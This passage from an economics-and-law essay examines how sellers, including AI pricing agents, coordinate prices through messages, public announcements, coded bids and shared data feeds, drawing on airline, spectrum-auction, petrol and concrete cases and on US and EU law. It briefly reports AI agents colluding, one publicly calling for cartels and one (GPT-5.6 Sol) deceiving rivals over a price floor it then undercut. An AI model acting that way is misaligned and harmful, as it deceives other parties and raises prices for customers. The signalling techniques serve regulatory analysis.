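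The two lamp shops are at the other extreme. They sell the same product at the same cost, each can see the other's price, and $20 is an obvious target. Their agents can reach $20 just by watching each other. They may also exchange friendly emails about it, which a court would find, but customers would pay $20 either way. Anthropic's pricing game was close to this, because all the agents had the same wholesale price and could see one another's listings. The agents went on matching prices without their back-channel, and Anthropic describes this as collusion. Matching alone does not prove collusion, since competing sellers of an identical product also end up at the same price, a little above cost. Judging whether the agents colluded requires knowing how far above cost the matched price was, with messages and without.

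Between these extremes, messages help most with arrangements that sellers cannot easily signal through prices. One example is taking turns to win trades, because a seller that sits out a round needs to know that its turn will come.

A message can also change behaviour without producing any coordination. When GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the price floor for drinks that it then undercut, it sought its competitors' agreement by promising that everyone would sell out at a profit within days, according to Reece, so the message worked as a deception. Something similar happened without deception when Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their scores.

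### How the law treats direct contact

Private messages can violate antitrust law even if they did not change the price. If people had run the five auction sellers and agreed on asking prices in their messages, they would have been liable under the per se rule even if they had earned less than sellers who stayed silent. European law is at least as strict. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that contact at a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice, and that the presumption from *Anic* (that firms act on what they learn from each other) applies even then.

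The case for a strict rule does not depend on showing that the average message does harm. Messages did not clearly raise trade prices in the double auction, and some of the traders' proposals were empty. But the estimates from the auction suggest that buyers can lose heavily even when an attempt to collude fails, and a court that waited for proof of higher profits would miss that loss. An authority would also find it very hard to establish what the same two agents would have charged without the messages, since it cannot rerun the market. And customers gain little from letting two rivals' pricing agents discuss future prices in private.

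How strict the rule is should depend on what the messages are about, though. One lamp shop might buy surplus stock from the other, or the two might share a delivery van. Their agents would then have good reason to email each other about quantities and delivery times, and a ban on all contact would stop useful trade along with collusion. It is easier to give the pricing agent no channel to rivals and let another agent, which does not set prices, arrange the deliveries.

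Kaplow objects that a test based on communication catches colluders who needed to talk and misses those who did not. This objection also applies to agents. It supports adding other tools, such as regret audits, for cases without messages. It is a weaker reason to relax the rule on messages, because a ban can stop the sellers who need to talk.

An agent that asks a rival to raise prices and is refused has not broken Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement. In 1982 the president of American Airlines telephoned his counterpart at Braniff and told him to raise fares by 20%, promising to do the same the next morning. Braniff did not agree, but an appeals court held in 1984 that the call could amount to attempted monopolisation. That offence requires a firm to be dangerously close to monopoly power. American and Braniff together would have had that power at their shared hub in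 Dallas, but two lamp shops in a large city would not.

In Europe, receiving a proposal carries more legal risk. Suppose one shop's agent emails its pricing plans, and the other shop's agent decides in its private reasoning to ignore them, much as Opus 5.5 rejected collusion in the vending simulation. Customers are safe, but the presumption from *Anic* may still apply to the second shop because its agent said nothing. To protect its owner, the agent would have to reply that it will not discuss prices.

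## Public announcements and prices used as signals

An agent with no private channel to its rivals can still communicate with them in public. Suppose one lamp shop's agent posts a notice on its website: "From Monday, this lamp will cost $20." Customers can use the notice to buy the lamp before the price goes up. The other shop's agent can also read it as a proposal, and can accept by announcing the same price for the same day. If the other agent doesn't respond, the first takes the notice down before Monday and loses no sales, because it never charged the higher price.

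Customers lose little when two pricing agents stop emailing each other, but they need to see prices, sale dates and offers. A rule on public statements therefore has to prevent proposals to collude without hiding useful information from customers.

### How airlines negotiated through a fare database

The best-documented example of such a negotiation comes from US airlines. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), owned jointly by the major airlines, collected fares from nearly every domestic airline at least once each working day and sent them to the other airlines and to the computer systems travel agents used for booking. In 1992 the government sued ATP and eight airlines. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) describes how, according to the government, the airlines used the system to fix fares.

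A fare could carry a first ticket date, when it was due to go on sale, and a last ticket date, when it was due to end. It could also carry footnotes, each with a code such as "A" or "32". Travel agents could not see these codes, but the airlines had programs that sorted fares by code and date. A typical fare increase went as follows:

1. One airline filed higher fares with a first ticket date in the future, and put the same footnote code on all the fares it wanted to raise together.
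2. Rivals that agreed filed the same increase for the same date. Others filed different fares or routes as a counterproposal.
3. The airlines kept postponing the date while they negotiated, often for several weeks. If one airline held out, others filed low fares on routes that mattered to it and offered to remove them if it gave in.
4. When all the significant airlines had filed the same increase for the same date, the fares went up.

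An airline could change or withdraw a future fare at any point, so a failed proposal cost it nothing.

The airlines also used the system to get rid of discounts. In April 1989 American Airlines was offering a discount on a few flights a day between its hubs in Dallas and Chicago, and Delta began offering it on all its flights on that route. American matched Delta, but added a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, which were both Delta hubs, with the same footnote code and last ticket date. A Delta employee recognised this as "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Dallas–Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. Many travellers between Dallas and Chicago then paid up to $138 more for a round trip. American used the shared code and date to show Delta which fares to change,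 which it could not have done with a price cut alone.

Ticket dates could have helped travellers decide when to book, but they were wrong 54% of the time. In 28% of cases the fare was still on sale fifteen or more days after its last ticket date, and in 13% the airline withdrew it before that date.

The government identified more than fifty agreements. An economist working for the government estimated that one of them cost travellers at least $11 million on 29 of the 400 routes it affected. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that investigators estimated the total overcharge at up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992. The airlines settled without admitting anything, so no court tested these figures or ruled on whether the filings amounted to agreements.

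The settlement let ATP keep running and left current fares public. For ten years, it barred the airlines from publishing first ticket dates. They could use last ticket dates only for sales that they advertised to the public, or to match another airline's sale. They could not use codes to link fares on different routes. They also could not file a fare solely as a message, for example by putting a higher fare on sale beside an otherwise identical lower one, where nobody would buy it, and waiting for rivals to copy it. ATP could not show fare changes to airlines before sending them to the booking systems. The airlines could still respond to each other's published fares.

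### Messages in the last digits of a bid

Bidders in a US auction of radio spectrum signalled to each other using only the amounts they bid, whereas the airlines had a system built to carry their codes. In 1996 and 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold 1,479 licences at once over many rounds, and after each round it published every bid and the bidder's name. Each local market had a number of up to three digits. Bids often ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a bidder could put a market's number in the last three digits at almost no cost.

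*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how USWest and McLeod competed for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. After several rounds of competing bids there, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder. The last three digits, 378, were Rochester's market number. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more than its earlier bid to win Waterloo back. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 in another of McLeod's markets. McLeod spent a further $13,000 to recover that licence and let USWest have Rochester.

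Only six of the 153 registered bidders regularly sent signals like these, either with codes or with plainly retaliatory bids. They won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population covered. In the two blocks of licences open to large companies, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. Yet prices were not noticeably lower on the particular licences a bidder won after signalling. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that bidders signalled most where competition was fiercest, and that the threat of retaliation may have lowered prices elsewhere too. Their evidence is circumstantial because they inferred the bidders' intentions from the bids.

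In 1998 the Department of Justice charged three other bidders with using coded bids to agree to stop bidding against one another. It said the government had received less for licences in Indianapolis, Toledo and Lubbock as a result. All three cases came with proposed settlements.

### How much an announcement adds

A regulator needs to know whether public announcements raise prices by themselves, or only when they become as detailed as the airlines' negotiations. Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, compared three conditions in an experiment with 242 students. Some sellers could not communicate. Others could each announce one non-binding price before every period, as a number with no words attached. A third set had a minute of free typed chat instead. The competitive price was 54 or 55 and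 the monopoly price was 102. By periods 21 to 40, average prices were:

| Sellers | No communication | Price announcements | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, same costs | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| Two, different costs | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| Three, same costs | 56.3 | 57.7 | not tested |
| Four, same costs | not tested | 59.2 | 93.4 |

Announcements had very little effect with three or four sellers. Harrington and colleagues explain that in a pair, each seller only has to convince the other, whereas with three, a seller that believes an announcement may still doubt that the third seller believes it. Of the twelve pairs with the same costs, five reached prices near the monopoly level and five stayed near the competitive level. With so few pairs, the average price increase could be due to chance. Pairs with different costs also raised their prices, but they rarely settled on a stable arrangement.

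There were more than two airlines, and their costs differed, but they still reached agreements. Harrington and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the laboratory and real markets. One likely reason for it is that ATP also let airlines make counterproposals, trade a concession on one route for one on another, and explain a punishment, which made it more like chat than like the students' announcements.

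But even vague public statements can matter. In *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021) studied 520 earnings calls, in which airline executives discuss results with financial analysts. They looked for talk of "capacity discipline", which lawsuits had alleged was a signal to limit seats. When all the legacy carriers on a route (long-established airlines such as American and Delta) had used such language in their latest calls, each offered about 2% fewer seats there (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8% to 3.2%). Fares also tended to be higher.

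Aryal and colleagues found no reduction in seats when an airline talked about discipline but had no competitors on a route, or when some of its rivals had not mentioned discipline. Cuts would be expected in both cases if executives were only telling investors about reductions they would have made anyway. An airline also did not cut seats when all its legacy rivals had talked about discipline but it had not. However, seats were about 0.7% higher in the month before all the carriers counted as talking about discipline, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Aryal and colleagues still consider their assumptions reasonable.

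These results matter for the 1994 settlement because the phrase "capacity discipline" contains no dates, amounts or routes. The settlement allowed airlines to make general statements about future fares as long as they gave no dates or amounts for particular routes. The Department of Justice thought such statements were too general to help airlines coordinate.

### When the signal is a real price

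Sellers can also signal with prices that customers actually pay. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, traced how petrol retailers in Perth, Australia, did so under a government scheme called Fuelwatch. Every station must submit the next day's price by 2 p.m. The government publishes these prices that afternoon, and each station must charge the price it submitted for 24 hours from 6 a.m. Retailers therefore set their prices at the same time and cannot withdraw them if rivals choose different ones.

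Petrol prices in Perth moved in cycles, with a sudden jump followed by days of small cuts. In April 2009 BP, the largest retailer, began raising its prices on Wednesdays, and the others followed on Thursdays. In August Caltex moved its increases to Fridays, and the rest of the market except BP followed. BP kept to Wednesdays for four months, although its prices were 10–15% above its rivals' for two days every week. After a price war, BP resumed its Wednesday increases in early 2010, then one week raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The next week, the three other large retailers began raising prices on Thursdays.

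BP then gradually reduced the number of stations that went first. In six weeks it had no stations lead, apparently to test whether the other retailers would raise prices on Thursday anyway. Two retailers did not in the first test but did in later ones. From August 2012 BP no longer needed to lead. The retailers also settled on cutting prices by exactly two cents a litre each day between jumps. The average margin rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Part of that increase was a national trend, and comparisons with other Australian cities put the increase specific to Perth at between 1.00 and 3.49 cents.

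Firms can even negotiate through prices. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol retailers who used prices on a shared platform to make offers and counteroffers over their shares of profit. They took three years to settle. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, retailers in Melbourne coordinated without speaking, whereas Australian petrol cartels in the 1990s needed 40 to 45 phone calls.

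### Separating useful publicity from signals

Prompers and colleagues write that enforcers have traditionally found it difficult to distinguish lawful parallel conduct from illegal price signalling. The cases above suggest asking whether buyers can act on a statement, whether it commits the seller, and whether it concerns future intentions.

| Public statement | Can buyers act on it? | Does it commit the seller? | Is it about the future? |
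|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on sale now at $20 | Yes | Yes, for each sale | No |
| Advertised sale that ends on Sunday | Yes | Partly, since the shop can extend it | Yes |
| Fare with a first ticket date | Not until that date | No | Yes |
| Higher fare beside an identical lower one | Only by overpaying | In name only | In effect |
| Market number at the end of a bid | No | The bid does, but the code does not | Yes |
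| "Capacity discipline" on an earnings call | Investors can, but travellers can do little | No | Yes |
| Perth station's price for tomorrow | Yes | Yes, for 24 hours | Yes |

A ban on all statements about the future would be too broad, because it would cover the advertised sale and the Perth prices, which help people decide when to buy. A better guide is whether the seller is committed to the price it announces. A seller that has to honour a high price loses customers whenever its rivals don't follow, so proposing an increase this way is risky. Commitment does not rule out signalling, though, since BP was willing to accept those losses for months. In doubtful cases, it also helps to ask whether the seller would have any reason to publish the information if rivals could not read it. An advertised sale would still attract customers, but a footnote code that customers cannot see would not.

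### Agents' offers, price feeds and forum posts

Agents make commitment harder to judge because they can change prices quickly. Suppose both lamp shops charge $11 and earn $50 a day each, with sales spread evenly around the clock. An agent that raises its price to $20 and waits a full day for its rival to follow loses $50. If it shows $20 for thirty seconds and then goes back to $11, it loses less than two cents on average. A customer could have accepted the $20 offer, but as a signal it cost the seller almost as little as a first ticket date. The measure of commitment is how much business the seller puts at risk, which depends on how long the offer stays up and how many buyers see it.

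Many shops also publish their prices as a data feed for comparison sites and other software. The feed may include fields for a start date, a promotion code or a description. A learning agent can respond only to the data its designers give it, but a language-model agent can read a sentence in any of these fields. But buyers' agents may make some advance notice more valuable. Byrne and de Roos estimate that only 10–15% of shoppers in Perth actively use the Fuelwatch site each day. A buyer's agent could check tomorrow's price before every purchase and delay the order if waiting would save money. A future price in a feed would then pass the first two tests if the seller had to honour it.

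A post on a public forum is different because an agent can write whatever it likes. It can propose a price, threaten a rival or divide up customers, as people can in a chat room. Harrington's chat results are therefore a better guide to the likely effects of such posts than his results for announced numbers, although customers and authorities can read the posts too. The agent that called for cartels on Moltbook did so publicly. Publicity makes such a proposal easier to detect, but the proposal gives customers no information they can use when buying a lamp.

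No published experiment appears to have language-model sellers announce future prices in public. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is similar in some respects, since it simulates a shopping site where sellers can exchange messages before listing their products. But the prices are fixed, and sellers choose only the quality of their goods and what to claim about it. The researchers use the messages mainly to put sellers under financial pressure, so the study cannot show how announcements affect prices. A direct test could repeat Harrington's experiment with language-model sellers and compare announcements that sellers can withdraw with ones they must honour.

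Language-model sellers lead and follow through ordinary prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a larger model can hold a high price that a smaller competitor then follows. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), nobody told the agents which of them should lead, and the model that kept the market at a high price earned the least of the three that colluded. Its rivals priced a few cents below it, and once the market had settled, it responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Leading cost this model money, as it had cost BP.

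### Limits that leave prices visible

A ban on public prices would stop this kind of leadership, but it would also weaken the incentive to compete. When every customer compares prices, a lamp shop that undercuts a rival's $20 price by a cent almost doubles its profit. If only a tenth of customers could compare prices, the same cut would win just five extra customers and raise its profit from $500 to about $549. In Bichler's experiments, agents competed harder when they could not see a rival's price, but customers could still see prices. Hiding prices only from rivals is difficult on an open website, where a rival's agent can browse like any shopper.

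A platform could impose a narrower limit by refusing to list a future price unless the seller lets customers reserve at that price immediately. Customers would lose some warnings of price rises, although warnings as unreliable as the airlines' dates are of little use. The platform could also make sure that rivals don't receive price changes before buyers do, as the settlement required of ATP.

Another limit would stop sellers from immediately withdrawing offers. If an increase had to stay in place for a day, sellers could no longer use the thirty-second signal. The minimum period should apply only to increases, so that a shop can still cut its price at any time. In Perth, retailers learned to coordinate despite Fuelwatch, a strict version of this rule that held every price for 24 hours. Its fixed daily timetable may even have helped them by letting every retailer see exactly when the others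 had changed their prices.

Regulators can also restrict the precision of bids and prices. The FCC later made bidders choose from a short menu of increments, at first nine, and in some auctions it hid their identities. Bajari and Yeo (2008) explain in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* that such rules should in theory make tacit collusion more difficult. Bidders could still signal through their menu choices. Three choices from nine options allow 729 combinations, enough to identify any of the auction's 493 markets, but the bidders would need a shared code and three bids for each message. For shops, a platform could remove the free-text fields that buyers don't use and round prices to the nearest ten cents. Rounding to whole dollars would go too far, because a lamp shop that wanted to undercut $20 would have to charge $19, and would earn $900 that day instead of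 $999.

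## Exchanging data with competitors

Instead of making proposals, the lamp shops could send each other a file every night listing the day's sales, costs and private discounts. This could help them collude because each shop would learn things about the others that posted prices don't show. An investigator who read the file would find no offer or acceptance.

The CMA treats information as competitively sensitive if it reduces uncertainty in the market and could influence other businesses' strategies. Sales figures fit this description even though they contain no plans, because they can reveal that a seller is secretly undercutting the others.

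### How sales reports expose a secret discount

Suppose both lamp shops post a price of $20 but can also email discount codes to customers. A bad week could then mean either weak demand or a rival's discount. In *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), the economists Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed that sellers in this position can earn more by reporting their sales to each other than they ever could in silence. Some invented numbers show how this works:

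1. While both shops really charge $20, each has a good week half the time. Demand affects both, so in 90% of weeks they both do well or both do badly.
2. If one shop secretly discounts, the other's chance of a good week falls only from 50% to 45%. Its own sales tell it almost nothing.
3. The shops start reporting each week whether sales were good or bad, and begin a price war if the reports differ.
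4. Honest shops' reports differ in 10% of weeks. A discounter sells well whatever demand is like, so its own sales no longer help it predict the other shop's report. Its best guess is "bad" every time, which is wrong in 45% of weeks.

Suppose a secret discount earns a shop an extra $100 a week. To deter it, the added risk of a price war multiplied by the war's cost to the discounter must be at least $100. Without reports, a shop can start a war only in response to its own bad weeks. Discounting then raises the risk of war by five percentage points, so each war must cost the discounter $2,000. Even if no shop discounts, a war would follow half of all weeks, costing each shop an average of $1,000 per week of collusion. With reports, discounting raises the risk by 35 points, so a war needs to cost only about $286, and shops that don't discount lose an average of about $29 a week. If collusion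 earns each shop an extra $500 a week before the cost of wars, it is profitable only with reports.

Neither shop can check the other's reports. But a shop that has had a good week expects its rival to report one too, so a truthful report is the most likely to match the rival's. Awaya and Krishna prove that, under the conditions they identify, no strategy without communication is as profitable.

Cartels have kept similar accounts. In the 1990s, makers of lysine, an animal-feed additive, reported their sales by phone or mail to Kanji Mimoto of the Japanese company Ajinomoto, who compiled monthly scorecards. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less than theirs.

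Authorities have usually tolerated the exchange of totals, reasoning that a total does not identify the firm that cut its price. Awaya and Krishna (2020) re-examine this reasoning in *Information exchange in cartels*. It fails with two sellers, because each can subtract its own sales from the total to find the other's. With five, a seller whose sales fall while the total holds steady knows that it has lost customers to a rival, and it can start a general price war without knowing which one.

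### Danish concrete

In October 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish what individual plants actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete. Producers had stable list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, which averaged 25–31% of the list price. The authority hoped builders would use the figures to find better deals. It collected invoice prices from 18 plants each quarter and, usually about three months later, published each plant's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices.

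Instead, average prices for the two grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%, according to Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*. The change was sharpest around Aarhus, where four plants supplied nearly the whole local market. Prices at these plants rose by 20–25% between the first figures, published on 8 April 1994, and the second, published on 5 July. Their prices had varied by up to 30% around the average, but this variation eventually shrank to 2–4% as the largest discounts disappeared.

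Shortages are unlikely to explain the price increase. Danish concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994 as construction recovered, but in 1987, when production was more than 50% higher, plants had used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices barely changed in 1994, and cement became cheaper. The study's main weakness is that Albaek and colleagues had no earlier prices and no data from regions where the authority published nothing, so they could not estimate how much prices would have risen without publication. Publication is still the most convincing cause, given the timing of the increase and the disappearance of discounts. The authority stopped publishing in December 1996, after observing that the gap between actual and list prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen.

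The producers probably could not have arranged this exchange themselves. Albaek and colleagues point out that a firm with a reason to give secret discounts also has a reason to misreport its prices, and that the authority would have objected to a private scheme. The authority removed both obstacles by publishing figures from real invoices.

The figures supported collusion even though they were about three months old. A delay protects customers only if it is long relative to the sellers' patience. Under the condition for stable collusion, δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n, three equal sellers (n = 3) that value the next quarter's profit at 98% of this quarter's (δ = 0.98) could sustain a high price even if a price cut went unanswered for 20 quarters (k = 20). The sellers do need to find out about the cut eventually, and before 1994 the concrete producers might never have found out.

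### Petrol prices every fifteen minutes

Australian petrol retailers had much fresher data. A company called Informed Sources collected prices from its subscribers' stations every 15 or 30 minutes and showed each subscriber all the others' prices. By 2014 its subscribers included the five largest retailers, which set prices at more than two-thirds of Australian stations. Drivers could read the price board at any station they passed, but had no access to the live data.

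*Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) explains how such a platform lets a retailer signal a price increase while losing few sales. Without the platform, a retailer that wants to lead an increase could start at a busy station in the city centre, where rivals will notice but many customers will leave. It could instead start at a quiet suburban station and lose few sales, but rivals might take hours to notice, or pretend that they hadn't. With the platform, the retailer can raise the price briefly at the quiet station and know that every subscriber will see it. Byrne and colleagues call this a flare. The lamp agent that showed $20 for thirty seconds signalled in the same way, and a shared feed makes this more reliable because competitors are sure to see the price.

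The Australian competition regulator sued Informed Sources and the five retailers in 2014, and the parties settled in December 2015. Coles agreed to leave the platform the following April. The other four retailers could stay as long as consumers got access to the same information at the same time.

Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, estimate that margins in Melbourne then rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, increases of around 50%. (Two of the researchers had worked for the regulator in the case and one for the retailer 7-Eleven.) The platform had begun sending people to record prices at about three-quarters of Coles's stations every day, so the rivals could still see most of Coles's prices, while Coles could no longer see theirs as quickly or as fully.

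It seems odd that a retailer would charge more because it knows less. The explanation is that Coles could no longer react quickly to its rivals, so they could count on it to hold its price. Byrne and colleagues illustrate this with two sellers at opposite ends of a street. If t is the cost to a customer of travelling the full length of the street, each seller does best with a margin of

(rival's margin + t) / 2.

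When t is 8 cents and the sellers choose at the same time, both settle on a margin of 8 cents. If Coles has to choose first and its rival can respond, Coles knows that every extra cent it adds will lead the rival to add half a cent. Coles's best margin is therefore 12 cents, and the rival responds with 10. Coles sells less, but its profit per potential customer rises from 4 cents to 4.5, while the rival's rises from 4 to 6.25.

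The figures from Melbourne follow this pattern. Coles's market share fell by a third and its daily profits rose by about 4%, while its rivals' profits rose by 38–77%. Drivers did not get the promised benefit, because the settlement barely changed the price-comparison apps they could use.

This episode shows what happened when one retailer lost access to the data. It does not show how much the exchange had already raised prices, so it is no evidence that sharing was harmless. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) warn in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* that removing only one participant from a platform may fail to disrupt coordination. In Bichler's experiments, hiding each language-model agent's price from the other usually made them compete harder. A regulator that cuts a data feed should therefore cut it for all the competing agents at once and check that nobody rebuilds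 it by other means.

### When publishing prices lowers them

Germany began requiring petrol stations to report every price change to a central database in 2013. The database passed the prices to apps and websites in real time, and within a year 44 of them were showing drivers the prices. Montag reports that, compared with France, diesel became 2–4 cents a litre cheaper and petrol 4–6 cents cheaper, a large change given that margins were only around 10 cents.

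German stations already knew a good deal about their rivals' prices, so they learned little from the database, while drivers learned much more. Diesel drivers cover about twice as many kilometres as petrol drivers and were probably better informed to begin with, which would explain why diesel prices fell less. *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026) concludes that disclosure works best when consumers start out poorly informed, there are many sellers, and campaigns publicise the data.

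The result depends on which countries Germany is compared with, however. Economists who used a panel of 27 European countries instead of France alone found that both petrol and diesel prices in Germany had increased. Evidence from Israeli supermarkets supports the more favourable finding. In *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, Ater and Rigbi (2019) found that prices fell by 4–5% after the government made chains post all their prices online. Low-priced chains then used newspapers' price comparisons in their advertising.

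Danish concrete producers, by contrast, learned about discounts that had been hidden from them, and four plants were enough to supply almost all of Aarhus. Informed Sources gave live data to retailers but not to drivers. Publishing a price is therefore more likely to help customers if they can act on it and sellers already know it. The lamp shops' posted prices meet both conditions, but their private discount codes do not.

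### How US law treats an exchange

US courts can treat an arrangement to exchange data as an agreement under the Sherman Act even if nobody has agreed on a price. In *United States v. Container Corp* (1969), a Supreme Court case, the makers of about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States told competitors, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. The Court accepted that the firms had no agreed price schedule. Prices had been falling, and new firms could easily enter the market. The Court still ruled against the firms because the exchange had stabilised prices and weakened competition.

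The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted this with two cases from 1925. In one, flooring manufacturers shared statistics that did not identify the parties to any sale. In the other, cement makers exchanged details of specific sales to stop contractors from ordering more cheap cement than a job required. Data about named customers can therefore have a legitimate use. Justice Abe Fortas, concurring in *United States v. Container Corporation of America*, wrote that the exchange in that case was not a per se violation, so a court needed proof that it restrained trade unreasonably.

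*United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) confirmed this approach. Plasterboard manufacturers had phoned one another to check the prices they were offering to particular customers. They argued that they had to verify a rival's offer before they could lawfully match it for one customer and not others. The Supreme Court rejected this argument but recognised that exchanging information can make markets more competitive. The effect depends on the industry's structure and the nature of the information, and exchanging current prices carries the greatest risk.

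*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) concerned workers' pay. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Todd v. Exxon Corporation*, fourteen oil companies that made up 80–90% of the industry shared salary data through a consultant and used it to set pay. LexPlug's *Todd v. Exxon Corp* describes how they compared jobs that did not quite match by measuring each against a job at Chevron and adding a percentage adjustment. An appeals court allowed the employees' lawsuit to proceed under the rule of reason. It considered how recent and specific the data was and whether the public could see it. The companies had shared current salaries and future plans with each other but not with their employees, who might have used the figures to ask for higher pay.

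For many years, firms could design a data exchange to fit a "safety zone", a set of conditions under which the US authorities were unlikely to object. The authorities wrote these conditions for health care in 1993 and widened them in 1996, but firms in other industries relied on them too. A third party had to run the exchange, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five firms had to contribute to each statistic, and none could account for more than 25% of it. The Danish figures would have failed because they identified each plant, though they were almost old enough to qualify.

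The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the health-care statements in 2023. In December 2024 they also withdrew their guidelines on collaborations among competitors, issued in 2000, partly because the guidelines did not address AI and algorithmic pricing. On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry to help write a replacement. The American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* argued that firms had been left with "no guidance at all". This overstates the problem, since the cases above still apply, but those cases set no numerical limits that a firm could build into an agent.

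The American Action Forum suggests new limits on how recent the data can be, how many firms must contribute and how large any one contributor's share can be. It cites Agri Stats, a company that distributed data among meat producers, as an example of what can go wrong. The Department of Justice alleged that the company's reports helped producers raise prices, and that loose anonymisation made it easier for producers to identify one another. Agri Stats settled the case.

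### How EU law treats an exchange

EU law is stricter about sharing future plans. In *T-Mobile Netherlands*, mobile operators met once and discussed reducing the commission they paid to dealers, not the prices customers paid. The European Court of Justice held that an exchange has an anticompetitive object if it can remove uncertainty about what the participants intend to do. Proof that prices rose is then unnecessary.

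In *Banco BPN/BIC Português* (2024), the Court applied this to an exchange with no wider cartel behind it. Every month for more than a decade, Portuguese banks had sent one another their lending volumes and the interest margins they planned to charge on loans. The Court held that such an exchange can restrict competition by object on its own. The planned margins were decisive because they revealed how the banks intended to change their terms.

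The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply similar reasoning to other kinds of data. They treat exchanges of prices and pricing intentions, and of current and future production capacity, as examples of restrictions by object. They are less strict about old or properly aggregated data, though they set no single age at which data becomes harmless. Data counts as genuinely public only if customers and outside firms can get it as easily as the firms in the exchange. Informed Sources' feed would have failed this test, even though every price in it was displayed on a roadside board.

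### The lamp shops' file, field by field

The courts and the Commission consider much the same factors: the age of the data, how aggregated it is, whether the public can get it, how often firms exchange it and whether it reveals future plans. If the two lamp shops' agents exchange a file every night, these factors suggest different rules for different fields in the file.

| Field | What the other agent could do with it | Suggested rule |
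|---|---|---|
| Current unit cost | Work out how far the shop could cut its price | Keep private |
| Stock on hand | Charge more when the shop has nearly sold out | Keep from the pricing agent |
| Current quotes to named customers | Detect and match secret discounts | Ban |
| Planned prices | Make the same increase on the same day | Ban |
| Average prices from a year ago | Little, unless discounts are seasonal | Allow with enough sellers |

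Planned prices are the clearest case for restriction because they give a rival the information it needs to follow an increase. Quotes to named customers come next because they closely resemble the information the box makers exchanged in *Container* and reveal the discounts that make collusion hard to sustain.

The effect of sharing costs is less certain. Byrne and colleagues note that in economists' models, the effect of sharing information on welfare depends on what firms share and how they compete. But the lamp shops have little reason to share their costs, and a shop that knows its rival pays $10 a lamp can tell how low the rival could go in a price war. If both shops want to negotiate a discount from their supplier, a purchasing agent can handle the figures without passing them to the agent that sets prices.

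Sharing stock figures can raise prices even without collusion. Suppose one shop has only 20 lamps left for the day's 100 customers. If the other shop's agent doesn't know this, it has to charge a little over $10 in case its rival undercuts it, but if it knows, it can charge $20 to the 80 customers the rival can't serve and earn $800. If a shop uses a separate agent to trade surplus lamps with its rival, that agent should tell the pricing agent only how many lamps its own shop has.

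Averages are the safest field to share, but an average of only two shops lets each work out the other's price. If the average price last December was $18 and one shop charged $20, it knows the other charged $16. It may then expect another Christmas discount this December. An average of five or more shops would reveal much less, provided no shop dominates it.

Frequent updates can reveal individual price changes that an average would otherwise hide. Suppose a platform shows the simple average of five shops' private prices and refreshes it after every change. If the average falls from $15.00 to $14.80, one shop has just cut its price by a dollar. An agent can monitor the average continuously and respond within seconds, whereas a person who reads a quarterly report sees only the combined effect of many changes. Rules that require a minimum number of contributors should therefore also limit how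 often the average is updated.

Old data may also be more useful to an agent than the law assumes. Year-old prices are little help in predicting a manager who has since changed strategy, but a pricing program may follow the same rule for years. A rival's agent could use last year's hourly prices to estimate that rule and predict how the program will respond to a price rise. Deleting the most recent year of data would not prevent this if the rule had stayed the same. Averaging prices over many sellers would help more because it hides how each one responded.

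### What experiments on agents can say about these rules

Bichler's comparison of raw price histories with summaries comes closest to testing aggregation, but the researchers limited what agents could learn from a market rather than having them send each other costs, stock levels or private quotes. In Fish's main experiment, each agent always saw its rival's past prices and never its rival's sales, so the results cannot separate the effect of seeing prices from the effect of seeing sales.

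Zeng and Rudzicz let allies in *Liar's Bar* tell each other which cards they held, and the allies' scores rose. But the allies also exchanged plans and promises, so sharing their cards may not have caused the improvement.

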